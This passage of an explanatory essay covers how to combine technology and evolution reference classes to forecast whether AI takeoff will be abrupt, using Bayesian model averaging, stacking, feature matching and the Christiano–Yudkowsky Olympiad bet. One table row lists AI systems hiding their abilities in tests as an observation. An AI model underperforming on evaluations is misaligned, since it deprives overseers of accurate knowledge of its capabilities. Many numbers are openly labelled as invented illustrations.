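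The catch-all's weight is harder to update because the catch-all stands for possibilities that nobody has described, so the probability of an observation under it is a guess. Suppose technology, evolution and the catch-all have weights of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, and the forecaster sees something that had a 2% chance under technology and a 4% chance under evolution. If the forecaster guesses that it had a 20% chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's weight rises to 0.66 and the forecast rises from 0.32 to 0.45. The forecaster can make that guess before the observation, when it is harder to bend it towards a preferred answer.

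### From a list of cases to a model of the path

The second step requires the probability, under each reference class, of something observed before takeoff, and the class alone doesn't supply it. A forecaster who knows only that one technology in eighteen was abrupt can't infer how likely it is that AI companies' revenue will triple next year. The forecaster first has to model the path that leads up to the outcome in each class.

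This is feasible for technologies because the invented membership rule required thirty years of performance records, so the forecaster can look up how often a given sign appeared. If fourteen of the eighteen technologies earned steadily rising revenue for ten years before they became essential, Laplace's rule gives that sign a probability of 15/20, or 0.75.

Evolution has only one case, so Laplace's rule gives every sign a probability of either one-third or two-thirds, depending on whether it appeared in the human lineage. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as the equivalent of revenue for *Homo erectus*, and how many years of AI research correspond to a million years of evolution. Changing either choice changes the likelihood ratio. Much of the apparent evidence about AI may therefore reflect how the forecaster matched evolutionary history to the history of AI.

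A forecaster can instead base each class's path model on the arguments of people who favour that class. But these arguments lead to the same predictions for most of the path. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

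### What steady progress shows

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini that month to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

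Gradualists might count this as a success, but the likelihood ratio is close to one because Yudkowsky also expects steady progress until shortly before the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology class gives a 95% chance of another steady year and the evolution class gives 90%. One steady year lowers the evolution class's weight from 0.30 to 0.29. Five in a row, if they are independent, lower the weight to 0.25 and the forecast from 0.27 to 0.24. If the evolution class allows a jump only once AI is close to human generality, even this small change is too large for the years before then.

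The index's trend also steepened in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI. o1-mini scored almost 7 points above the previous record, which was less than three months old. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about ten months, so it was roughly seven months ahead of trend. AI Impacts recorded only jumps that were at least ten years ahead. A gradualist can call the change an ordinary improvement in method, and an advocate of the abrupt view can say that one new idea nearly doubled the pace. Neither interpretation deserves much credit unless its supporters gave the change a probability beforehand.

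How steady a trend looks depends partly on the scale used to plot it. Epoch AI also tracks the research group METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. It takes the logarithm of these times to make the progress approximately linear, because the same data in plain hours would curve sharply upwards. The index is also limited for this purpose because nobody knows how many of its points correspond to a doubling of world output.

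### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they disagreed about and could observe soon, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which top school students attempt six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

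In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level results on the International Math Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the two systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI tested its model in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the organisers certified Google DeepMind's result, while OpenAI had not entered the contest and tested its model on the problems separately.

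The wording had left some doubt, because Yudkowsky had referred to the capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano had referred to a system built before the contest. On the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would apply the stricter test to the 2025 contest. According to a comment under his original post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

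Yudkowsky had given the result a probability of 0.16 and Christiano 0.08, so the likelihood ratio is two in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. If the forecaster in the running example uses Yudkowsky's probability for the evolution class and Christiano's for the technology class, the result raises evolution's weight from 0.30 to 0.46 and the forecast from 0.27 to 0.36.

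That would be a mistake, because neither man derived his probability from his view of takeoff. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Progress in proving theorems had no real trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. By the same arithmetic, a commenter who gave 30%, based on what he called just an intuition, would earn almost four times as much credit as Christiano, though he said nothing about apes or steam engines.

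Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, this is a move from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the slow scaling-up of machine learning does. He said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. This is what happened in 2025, when neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest under his definition.

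How the gold medal came about further weakens the case for abruptness. In 2024, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems. Epoch AI argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, it puts those five between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. By May, Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 in another competition. Epoch AI thinks the main advance was reliability, because each system had only one attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but it followed fairly small steps, which is how he thinks progress usually happens.

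Evidence of an early takeoff is easy to mistake for evidence of an abrupt one, but an early takeoff can still be gradual. A gold medal in 2025 was good evidence that powerful AI would arrive earlier than Christiano had thought, and he said that such a result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Christiano first suggested that an observer who trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more reasonable. Christiano agreed that his suggestion was too strong as a prescription and moved it to a footnote. With a likelihood ratio of 1.05, evolution's weight in the running example rises from 0.30 to 0.31, and the forecast stays below 0.28.

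A forecaster can also calculate how much to discount the evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the men's probabilities followed from their views of takeoff, and that otherwise the probability of a gold medal is 12% under both classes. The probability is then 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.12, or 12.8%, under the evolution class and 11.2% under the technology class. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, and the forecast rises only to 0.29. The one-in-five figure is invented, but writing it down lets others dispute it.

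### When none of the classes is right

Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the listed models is true. *Dynamic Online Ensembles of Basis Expansions* (2024) explains that when this assumption holds, the method is the best possible with enough data. Even when it doesn't hold, the weight on the model closest to the truth approaches one.

Suppose the forecaster watches for a sign that may appear in any given month. The technology class gives it a 20% chance each month, the evolution class gives it 60%, and the true rate is 45%. If it appears in nine of twenty months, the likelihood ratio is 9.6 in favour of the evolution class, whose weight rises from 0.30 to 0.80. After a hundred months at the same rate, the weight is above 0.999. The forecaster is then almost certain of a class whose rate is 15 points too high. A fixed mixture with 62.5% on evolution and 37.5% on technology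 would give exactly 45%, but the method keeps shifting weight toward a single class.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls Bayesian model averaging "soft model selection" because its weights express only uncertainty, given limited data, about which model is the true one. In his example, a point is positive if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. As the data grow, Bayesian model averaging does worse, because the circles are not quite symmetrical and it gradually puts all its weight on one of them. The same happens if one model has an error rate of 20% and another 19.99%.

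Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, show how quickly the weights can diverge. On a data set with 100 examples, a model that gets 95 right receives about 17 times the weight of a model that gets 94 right. They tested an alternative that treats each combination of models as a hypothesis. They gave each of ten decision trees, which are programs that sort examples by a series of simple tests, a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3. This produces 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, some of them identical after rescaling. They then used Bayes's rule to weight each combination by how well it fits the data.

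Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines the trees' predictions by voting, while boosting trains later trees mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. One study compared the methods on 50 public data sets.

| Method | Average accuracy on 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
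| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |
| The same, with weights sampled at random and refined | 84.02% |

Bayesian model averaging did worse than a single tree. It also did worse than bagging, but two of the 50 data sets account for about 70% of that shortfall. The lead of model combination over boosting was too small to be statistically significant. Monteith and colleagues then built one test, for a different type of model, in which a single component matched the truth exactly. In that test, Bayesian model averaging had an error rate of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for bagging. So the trouble comes from using the method when its assumption that one component is exactly right is false.

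For takeoff, the assumption is doubtful. AI might resemble past technologies in how companies invest and evolution in how abilities generalise, in which case no single class would be right. A forecaster could add such mixtures as hypotheses, but each one needs its own model of the path, and the few observations available would barely distinguish them. Minka's problem also takes a lot of data to appear, so a takeoff forecaster is more likely to cause it by mistakenly counting related observations as independent. Suppose five benchmark results each favour evolution with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but all reflect the release of one model. Multiplying the five ratios gives 7.6 and raises evolution's weight from 0.30 to 0.76, while counting the results as one observation raises it to 0.39.

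A weight that reaches zero can never recover, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) warns that rounding in computer programs can permanently eliminate a model this way. Forecasters can cause the same problem by giving a class zero weight after a few bad years.

### Stacking

Stacking is another way to choose weights that doesn't assume one model is true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) traces it to work by David Wolpert in 1992 and Leo Breiman in 1996. The statistician leaves out one past outcome, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing outcome. After repeating this for every outcome, the statistician chooses the fixed weights that would have given the combined predictions the best score. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*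 (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extends the method from single-number predictions to whole probability distributions, and argues that it is the appropriate method when none of the models is true.

In the example with the monthly sign, stacking gives evolution a weight of 62.5% and technology 37.5%, because the combined forecast then matches the observed rate of nine appearances in twenty months. More data at the same rate would not change these weights.

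Stacking chooses the weights that maximise a score averaged over many outcomes, as the formula in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) shows. With a single outcome, such as a takeoff, it would put all the weight on whichever class gave that outcome the higher probability. The weights would come too late to help forecast the takeoff and would reflect only that one result.

Forecasters could stack the classes on outcomes that do repeat, such as the yearly gain on Epoch AI's index. This would show which class predicts ordinary years better, but that is weak evidence of which class predicts the year ordinary progress ends, which is what forecasters need to know.

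*Bayesian Classifier Combination* (Kim and Ghahramani, 2012) takes a more flexible approach by modeling how each source's answers relate to the truth. The sources can even be human judges. This approach also needs many cases, because one answer from each source isn't enough to estimate how reliable that source is.

### Observations that would move the weights

An observation is useful when the two classes give it very different probabilities. Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky could not find a clean disagreement that would resolve well before the end. Yudkowsky did name events he thought would be more likely if Christiano were right, including the economy doubling in four years and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't accept the second, because he expected the main danger to come before anyone spent that much, but he thought he gave smaller sums a higher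 probability than Yudkowsky did.

The table lists observations that should change a forecast, based mostly on the two men's arguments.

| Observation | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 10% a year for several years | Technology | Arrives late, and a jump could still follow |
| Output grows by 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before | Evolution | Almost the event itself |
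| AI speeds up AI research modestly for years, by slowly growing amounts | Technology | The early years look the same before a jump |
| A small design change brings large gains in many unrelated fields, despite heavy earlier investment | Evolution | People can dispute afterwards what counts as small |
| Systems slightly weaker than the best earn nearly as much money | Technology | Prices also reflect competition and habit |
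| Systems slightly weaker than the best are nearly worthless, while the best transform an industry | Evolution | One industry may have its own threshold |
| Regulators keep capable systems out of use, or systems hide their abilities in tests | Abrupt takeoff, under either class | Shows a lag in effects rather than a jump in ability |

The row about 50% growth comes from a bet Christiano sketched, which Yudkowsky would win if such growth left no time for a four-year doubling. Christiano found the bet unsatisfying because it would pay out only right before the end. The row about AI research reflects Christiano's claim, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. That row is probably the most useful because people can measure the speed-up while it is still small.

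A forecaster using the table has to assign the probabilities before seeing the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology class gives a 60% chance that AI will speed up research in this gradual way over the next five years, and the evolution class gives 30%. If it happens, evolution's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and the forecast from 0.27 to 0.20. If it doesn't, evolution's weight rises to 0.43 and the forecast to 0.34. The overall chance of a gradual speed-up is 51%, and the average of the two new weights, weighted by probability, is the 0.30 that the forecaster started with. Anyone who would lower the forecast after seeing a gradual speed-up must therefore be ready to raise it if none appears.

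## Matching AI to each class feature by feature

Updating the weights requires future evidence, but forecasters already know a good deal about how companies develop AI. Feature matching uses this knowledge to compare AI with each class one feature at a time. The forecaster can then turn the matches into weights, or do without weights and use each class only for the part of the forecast it is informative about.

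### Turning matches into weights

The forecaster lists features that might affect how abruptly something develops. For each one, the forecaster judges whether AI is more like the technologies or more like the evolving hominids. Each class then gets a weight equal to its share of the matches. In the running example, with its invented counts, the list might have five features:

| Feature | In AI development | Closer class |
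|---|---|---|
| What the process selects for | Developers aim at usefulness | Technology |
| Number of competitors | Several companies build similar systems | Technology |
| Visibility of intermediate stages | Companies test and sell weaker systems along the way | Technology |
| Speed of feedback | Developers see results within months | Technology |
| Self-improvement | Systems help to build their successors | Evolution |

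The last row, self-improvement, is the hardest to judge. The forecaster counts it as a match with evolution because people who had learned more from one another could teach their children more.

AI matches the technology class on four of the five features, so that class gets a weight of 0.8 and the other class gets 0.2. With these weights, a linear pool gives 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21 and a logarithmic pool gives 0.17.

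Three of the four matches with technology share one cause, which is that developers are deliberately making a product. Companies release weaker systems along the way because they want to sell something useful, and their customers' reactions give them quick feedback. If the forecaster counts these three matches as one, three features remain, and two of them match technology. The weights become 0.67 and 0.33, and the linear pool rises to 0.29, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

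Double counting can also favour evolution. If the original list had split self-improvement into writing code, designing chips and planning experiments, evolution would have had three of seven matches and the pool would have been 0.34. One way to check for double counting is to ask whether one feature could change while the other stayed the same. If one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, its systems could still be useful, so the number of competitors is a separate feature. But feedback could hardly be slow if companies sold a new version every few months, so those two features overlap.

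Counting also treats every feature as equally important. A forecaster who thinks self-improvement matters as much as all the other features combined would give each class half the weight and get a pooled estimate of 0.38.

Some features match neither class. Self-improvement is arguably one of them, because culture improved what people knew but not the design of their brains. If the forecaster deletes it from the shortened list, only matches with technology remain and the forecast drops to 0.10. If the forecaster instead moves its third of the weight to the catch-all, which has a probability of 0.50, the forecast is 0.23. Both figures are below 0.29, even though self-improvement is one of the main reasons people expect an abrupt takeoff. Counting shows that AI differs from past cases in this respect, but not how the difference affects the speed of takeoff.

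### Which similarities count

Philosophers who study analogies have a more basic objection to counting matches. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha considers a rule under which every similarity between two things strengthens the conclusion that they share a further feature, and every difference weakens it. He rejects the rule because it justifies far too much. His example, from Peter Achinstein, compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" works for swans much as "has the same length as" works for lines. For instance, if one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this similarity is no reason to conclude that lines of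 equal length do too, because it has nothing to do with why swans flock.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. In the known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being predicted, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. The new case also must not be known to lack anything essential to how the known case works. For example, physicists once modeled heat conduction on fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

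Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, just as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and the fluid had in common, such as their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metals. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction to points, only that they went together, but his argument was still good.

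Bartha's account has two conditions. In the known case, there must be a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the predicted one. The new case must not be known to lack anything that this connection depends on.

To apply these conditions to the evolution class, a forecaster first has to say why the features of early hominids led to their leap in ability. If the leap came from a compact change to the brain, as Yudkowsky thinks, what matters is whether a similar change exists for AI, and the number of competing companies hardly matters. If it happened because natural selection had not been optimizing for useful abilities, as Christiano thinks, AI lacks the feature that the leap depended on, and the analogy fails regardless of other similarities. So the forecaster can't decide which features to score without taking a position on the cause of the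 leap, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

A closer match can weaken a prediction. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life less likely, so the closer match is no better a reason to expect life. The same could happen with takeoff. Suppose that AI developers, like natural selection, try enormous numbers of small changes. Counting this as a match with evolution would raise the forecast of a sudden takeoff, although trying many small changes probably makes progress smoother.

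### A list with certainty scores

In 2021 a researcher with a background in experimental physics went through the arguments about takeoff and evolution and listed seven similarities and seven differences. He scored each out of five for how certain he was that he had classified it correctly.

He gave five similarities a score of four: the timescales of progress, the computation needed to produce intelligence, the existence of thresholds, the effect of having more neurons, and the argument that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find if blind evolution found it. He gave three to the accumulation of culture and two to the structure of the learning system. Among the differences, he gave five to factors that could drive an intelligence explosion in AI but not in animals, such as copying, faster hardware and self-improvement. He gave four to changes in what evolution selected for, three each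 to energy use and the breadth of objectives, two each to data shortages and training environments, and one to the order in which skills develop.

The scores add up to 25 for the similarities and 20 for the differences, but they would make misleading weights, and the compiler did not use them that way. They measure how certain he was about each classification, not how much the feature matters. For example, someone could be certain that the human brain runs on about 20 watts while training an AI system takes vastly more energy, and still learn little about takeoff. A difference from evolution also isn't necessarily a similarity to technology. Giving evolution 25/45 of the weight, or 0.56, and technology the rest would produce a linear pool of 0.41. Removing the most confident entry, the drivers of an intelligence explosion, would raise that forecast to 0.45, even though those drivers are reasons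 to expect an abrupt takeoff.

Even the high-scoring similarities are uncertain evidence. Neuron count tracks ability fairly well from jellyfish to frogs to dogs to people, but an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human.

The compiler found his own list messy and was unsure what to make of it. He thought forecasters first needed to understand which properties must be alike and why, which is close to Bartha's requirement. He suggested sorting the comparisons by whether they concern the process that searches for intelligence, the intelligence it produces, or the effects on the world. Since a takeoff forecast is about effects, he expected details of the learning system to matter less.

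He trusted the comparisons more to show that something is plausible than to supply numbers. He considered evolution a reasonable analogy as long as people treat it only as an analogy, and he thought none of the arguments he had collected was rigorous enough to be a reference class forecast. He had no strong opinion about how much weight evolution should get relative to economic arguments. A forecaster who agrees with him should treat the evolution class's 0.67 as a placeholder.

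### Giving each class part of the causal story

A forecaster can list the steps that would lead to an abrupt takeoff and ask which class is informative about each one, instead of weighting the classes. For example, the first step might be a hidden capability gap, where a modest change to AI systems would bring an enormous gain in ability and earlier progress gives no sign of it. In the second step, developers leave the gap unclosed, so nobody gets part of the gain from slightly better systems before somebody gets all of it at once.

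The evolution class is evidence about whether a gap exists, because the step from apes to humans is the only known case of anything reaching general intelligence. The technology class is evidence about whether developers would leave that gap open, because it shows what competing developers did with improvements within their reach. If the probability of a gap is 0.67 and the probability that developers would leave it open is 0.3, the chance of an abrupt takeoff is 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20.

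The 0.3 is invented, but a forecaster could estimate such a figure by counting. If five of the eighteen technologies had a hidden gap, and one of those gaps stayed open until a single product closed it, Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 0.29.

If developers leave gaps unclosed only a tenth of the time, the forecast falls to 0.07, below the forecasts of both classes. A weighted average of 0.10 and 0.67 always lies between them, but the product of the two steps' probabilities can be lower because both steps have to happen.

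A forecaster should not use 0.1 just because it is the technology class's overall forecast. In the invented count, thirteen of the eighteen technologies had no hidden gap for developers to leave open. The evolution class's 0.67 already allows for the chance that AI has no gap either, so using the overall 0.1 would count that chance twice.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the two steps are independent, so that developers are as likely to miss a gap in general intelligence as they were to miss the gaps in past technologies. If gaps in intelligence are harder to notice, the second probability might be 0.6 and the forecast 0.40. Without an assumption about how the two steps are related, probabilities of 0.67 and 0.3 are compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.30 that both hold.

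In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo gives some reasons to doubt independence. He considers why other animals never developed advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and gives rough probabilities for three explanations:

- Such skills are not very useful to a species whose other mental and social skills are below human level (40%).
- They would be useful, but natural selection did not directly favour them (45%).
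- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Under Christiano's explanation, which is about natural selection, developers can close the gap early by aiming at usefulness. Under the other two, there may be little to gain until the other skills are in place, so even developers who pursue every useful improvement could see a sudden jump. If the chance that the gap stays unclosed is 0.3 if Christiano is right and 0.8 otherwise, Ngo's probabilities give an average of 0.58, and the forecast rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows that the reason for the gap can affect whether developers can close it.

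Ngo also asks which technologies to count. Progress in AI depends on both ideas and computing power, and computing power grows exponentially. If more computing power can make up for a missing idea, its steady growth smooths progress. If ideas make better use of computing power, an idea that comes late has more computing power to work with and causes a bigger jump. Ngo guesses that AI used to be in the first situation and may now be in the second. He would therefore compare AI with fields in which an essential resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing. On the other hand, he notes that an AI system can be valuable even if it lacks some abilities, because people can fill in for them, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive.

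The two-step story also leaves out other routes to an abrupt takeoff, such as self-improvement without a hidden gap, or regulators holding back capable systems so that their effects later arrive all at once. If these routes have a 15% chance of causing an abrupt takeoff when the two-step story fails, the forecast is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32. Self-improvement now raises the forecast, whereas in the scoring method the forecaster had to match it with a class it didn't fit.

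David Manheim prefers this kind of causal reasoning to weights. But in the comments under *Multitudinous outside views*, he also warns that a slightly more complex model often makes forecasts worse, because it hides uncertainty. His example is forecasters who predicted COVID deaths by extending a simple trend and allowing for large errors. Some then switched to a standard epidemic model, ran it a hundred times with different infection rates, and trusted the narrow range of results. When schools reopened or treatments improved, the model's assumptions no longer held. A takeoff forecast of 0.20 from two multiplied probabilities could mislead in the same way, since it depends on the causal story being complete.

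### Tests of forecasting from similar cases

Researchers have tested whether similarity improves forecasts in areas where they could check the outcomes. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts so that people wouldn't recognise them, and had the experts choose from three to six possible outcomes for each.

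Some experts just gave a prediction. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could and listed the similarities and differences. They rated each conflict's overall similarity from 0 to 10 and chose the outcome on the list closest to how it had ended. The researchers had decided beforehand to use the outcome of the conflict each expert rated most similar as that expert's prediction.

| Forecast | Average share correct over the eight conflicts |
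|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts' own predictions after rating similar conflicts | 42% |
| Outcome of the most similar conflict | 46% |
| All similar conflicts together, by four different rules | 39–40% |

The method did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts who thought of two or more similar conflicts, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time, although this figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Long careers in conflict management did not help. The mechanical rule helped because people don't always follow their own comparisons. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted the outcomes of the conflicts they had listed. Only 25% of these predictions were correct, whereas the rule would have been right in 45% of the same cases.

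The result for all the similar conflicts together is some evidence against combining classes by similarity. Three of the four rules used the similarity ratings, and none of them did better than choosing the most common outcome. All four did worse than using the single closest case. But the difference is only six or seven percentage points over eight conflicts, and the experts had to get one outcome exactly right. Averaging probabilities helps mainly by limiting the penalty for a confident mistake, which a test of right and wrong answers cannot measure.

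*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies that are more favourable to large classes. In the first, on private-equity investment decisions, a reference class of similar cases did better than a few cases the decision maker already knew well. The second tested a hybrid method, similarity-based forecasting, on film revenues. The private-equity result doesn't necessarily contradict Green and Armstrong's, since a familiar case is not always the most similar one. In Green and Armstrong's account of a planned oil refinery in Maine, officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and considered no others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

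The largest test used company sales. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, used data on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. It extends *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth*, a 2021 paper that matched firms on one variable at a time. For each firm, the method finds past firms that ranked close to it on variables such as profit margin and earlier growth. The spread of those firms' later sales growth becomes the forecast. If such forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the firms end up in the lowest tenth of their forecast range, half end up in the lower half, and so on. Theising added up the departures from this ideal at nine points in the range, so lower numbers are better:

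| Reference class | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the same industry | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| All recent firms | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.143 |
| Closest firms on the best single variable | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Closest firms on several variables, after merging related ones | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Grouping firms by industry, the most obvious choice, did worse than not grouping them at all. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing a class by its label, and "technology" is a much broader label than any industry.

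The last row also supports merging features that share a cause. Theising used principal component analysis to replace variables that move together with a few combined ones, then matched firms on those. This reduced the error by 71% for one-year forecasts and by 38% for ten-year forecasts, compared with matching on the best single variable. Matching on a large set of current and past variables without merging them produced 1.7 to 3.7 times the error of the best single variable.

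These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Theising tried 67,420 combinations of variables and methods for each forecast horizon and reported the best ones, some of which will have done well partly by luck. The test also measures only calibration, and a perfectly calibrated forecast can have a range so wide that it gives little information about a particular firm.

Theising's method assumes that the relationship between the variables and later growth stays stable over time, and needs many firms whose growth is already known. Takeoff forecasters have neither a stable relationship nor any past takeoffs. They can still borrow the procedures, such as listing the cases before rating them, merging related features and deciding in advance how to combine them.

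Forecasters can also test features within the technology class. Suppose that twelve of the eighteen technologies had several competing developers, and that the only abrupt case was among the other six. Laplace's rule gives 1/14, or 0.07, for technologies with several competitors and 2/8, or 0.25, for the rest. Since several companies are developing AI, a forecaster might lower the technology class's forecast from 0.10 to 0.07. But this is weak evidence, because if competition made no difference, the one abrupt case would have had a one-in-three chance of being among the six.

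The evolution class has only one member, so the forecaster can't compare hominids that had a feature with hominids that lacked it to see which made the leap. The similarity between AI and evolution therefore has to rest on an argument about causes, and the forecaster can't check how much weight that similarity deserves by counting past cases.

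## Checking a combined forecast, with published examples

Forecasters can't test their weights on past takeoffs, but they can check how they arrived at a forecast. Six questions, asked in this order, catch most of the ways a combined forecast goes wrong:

1. Did the forecaster fix the classes before knowing the answer?
2. What does each weight mean?
3. Do the reasons for the weights stand apart from the conclusion?
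4. How far does the forecast move when the weights do?
5. Which observation would change the weights?
6. Would any decision differ across the range of forecasts?

The order matters because varying the weights tells a forecaster little if nobody knows what they mean.

A dated list of classes and membership rules shows whether the forecaster chose them before seeing the result. Forecasters who think of a good class late can still include it, but they should report the forecast with and without it so that readers can judge the addition. Suppose someone thinks the running example's pooled forecast of 0.27 is too low, and only then adds multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion to the evolution class. That class's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and the pooled forecast rises to 0.31.

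A forecaster can clarify what a weight means by asking what a weight of 1 would mean. It could mean certainty that technology is the right reference class, or it could mean that AI shares every important feature with past technologies. The answer also determines which pool to use. A forecaster who can't answer probably chose the weight to suit the final forecast.

A good reason for giving a class a certain weight doesn't depend on what the class predicts. For example, competition between several companies to build AI would support the technology class even if most technologies had developed abruptly. But the claim that a 38% chance of an abrupt takeoff is far too high would no longer support the class in that case. A forecaster who relies on claims like this is open to the charge that combining classes only dodges the choice between them.

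### How far the weights move the forecast

In the running example, which uses invented counts, the technology class gives 0.10 and the evolution class gives 0.67, though the evolution estimate ranges from 0.18 to 0.75 under other starting assumptions. The table shows the linear pool for different weights and evolution estimates, with technology held at 0.10.

| Weight on technology | Evolution at 0.18 | Evolution at 0.67 | Evolution at 0.75 |
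|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

In the middle column, the forecast runs from 0.16 to 0.61, and each tenth of weight moved from technology to evolution adds almost six percentage points. In the column for 0.18, the same change in weights moves the forecast by only six or seven points in total. The effect of the weights depends on how much the classes' estimates differ, so a forecaster who varies only the weights can badly misjudge how uncertain the forecast is.

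Whether a wide range is a problem depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on an emergency plan that would save $50 million in an abrupt takeoff and nothing in a gradual one. The plan is worth funding if the probability of an abrupt takeoff exceeds 0.20. With evolution at 0.67, the forecast exceeds 0.20 as long as technology's weight is below about 0.82, so people who would give technology 0.3 and people who would give it 0.7 can agree to fund the plan. With evolution at 0.18, no weight brings the forecast up to 0.20. In that case the government should study what the step from apes to humans implies, since changing the weights can't change its decision.

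### Finding where two forecasters disagree

The same arithmetic can show whether two people differ over the weights or over what a class implies. Suppose Asha gives technology a weight of 0.8 and thinks abrupt changes are rare in general, so she puts evolution at 0.18. Ben gives technology 0.4 and puts evolution at 0.75. Their forecasts are 0.12 and 0.49. They can then try each other's inputs one at a time:

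| | Asha's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's estimate for evolution | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Ben's estimate for evolution | 0.23 | 0.49 |

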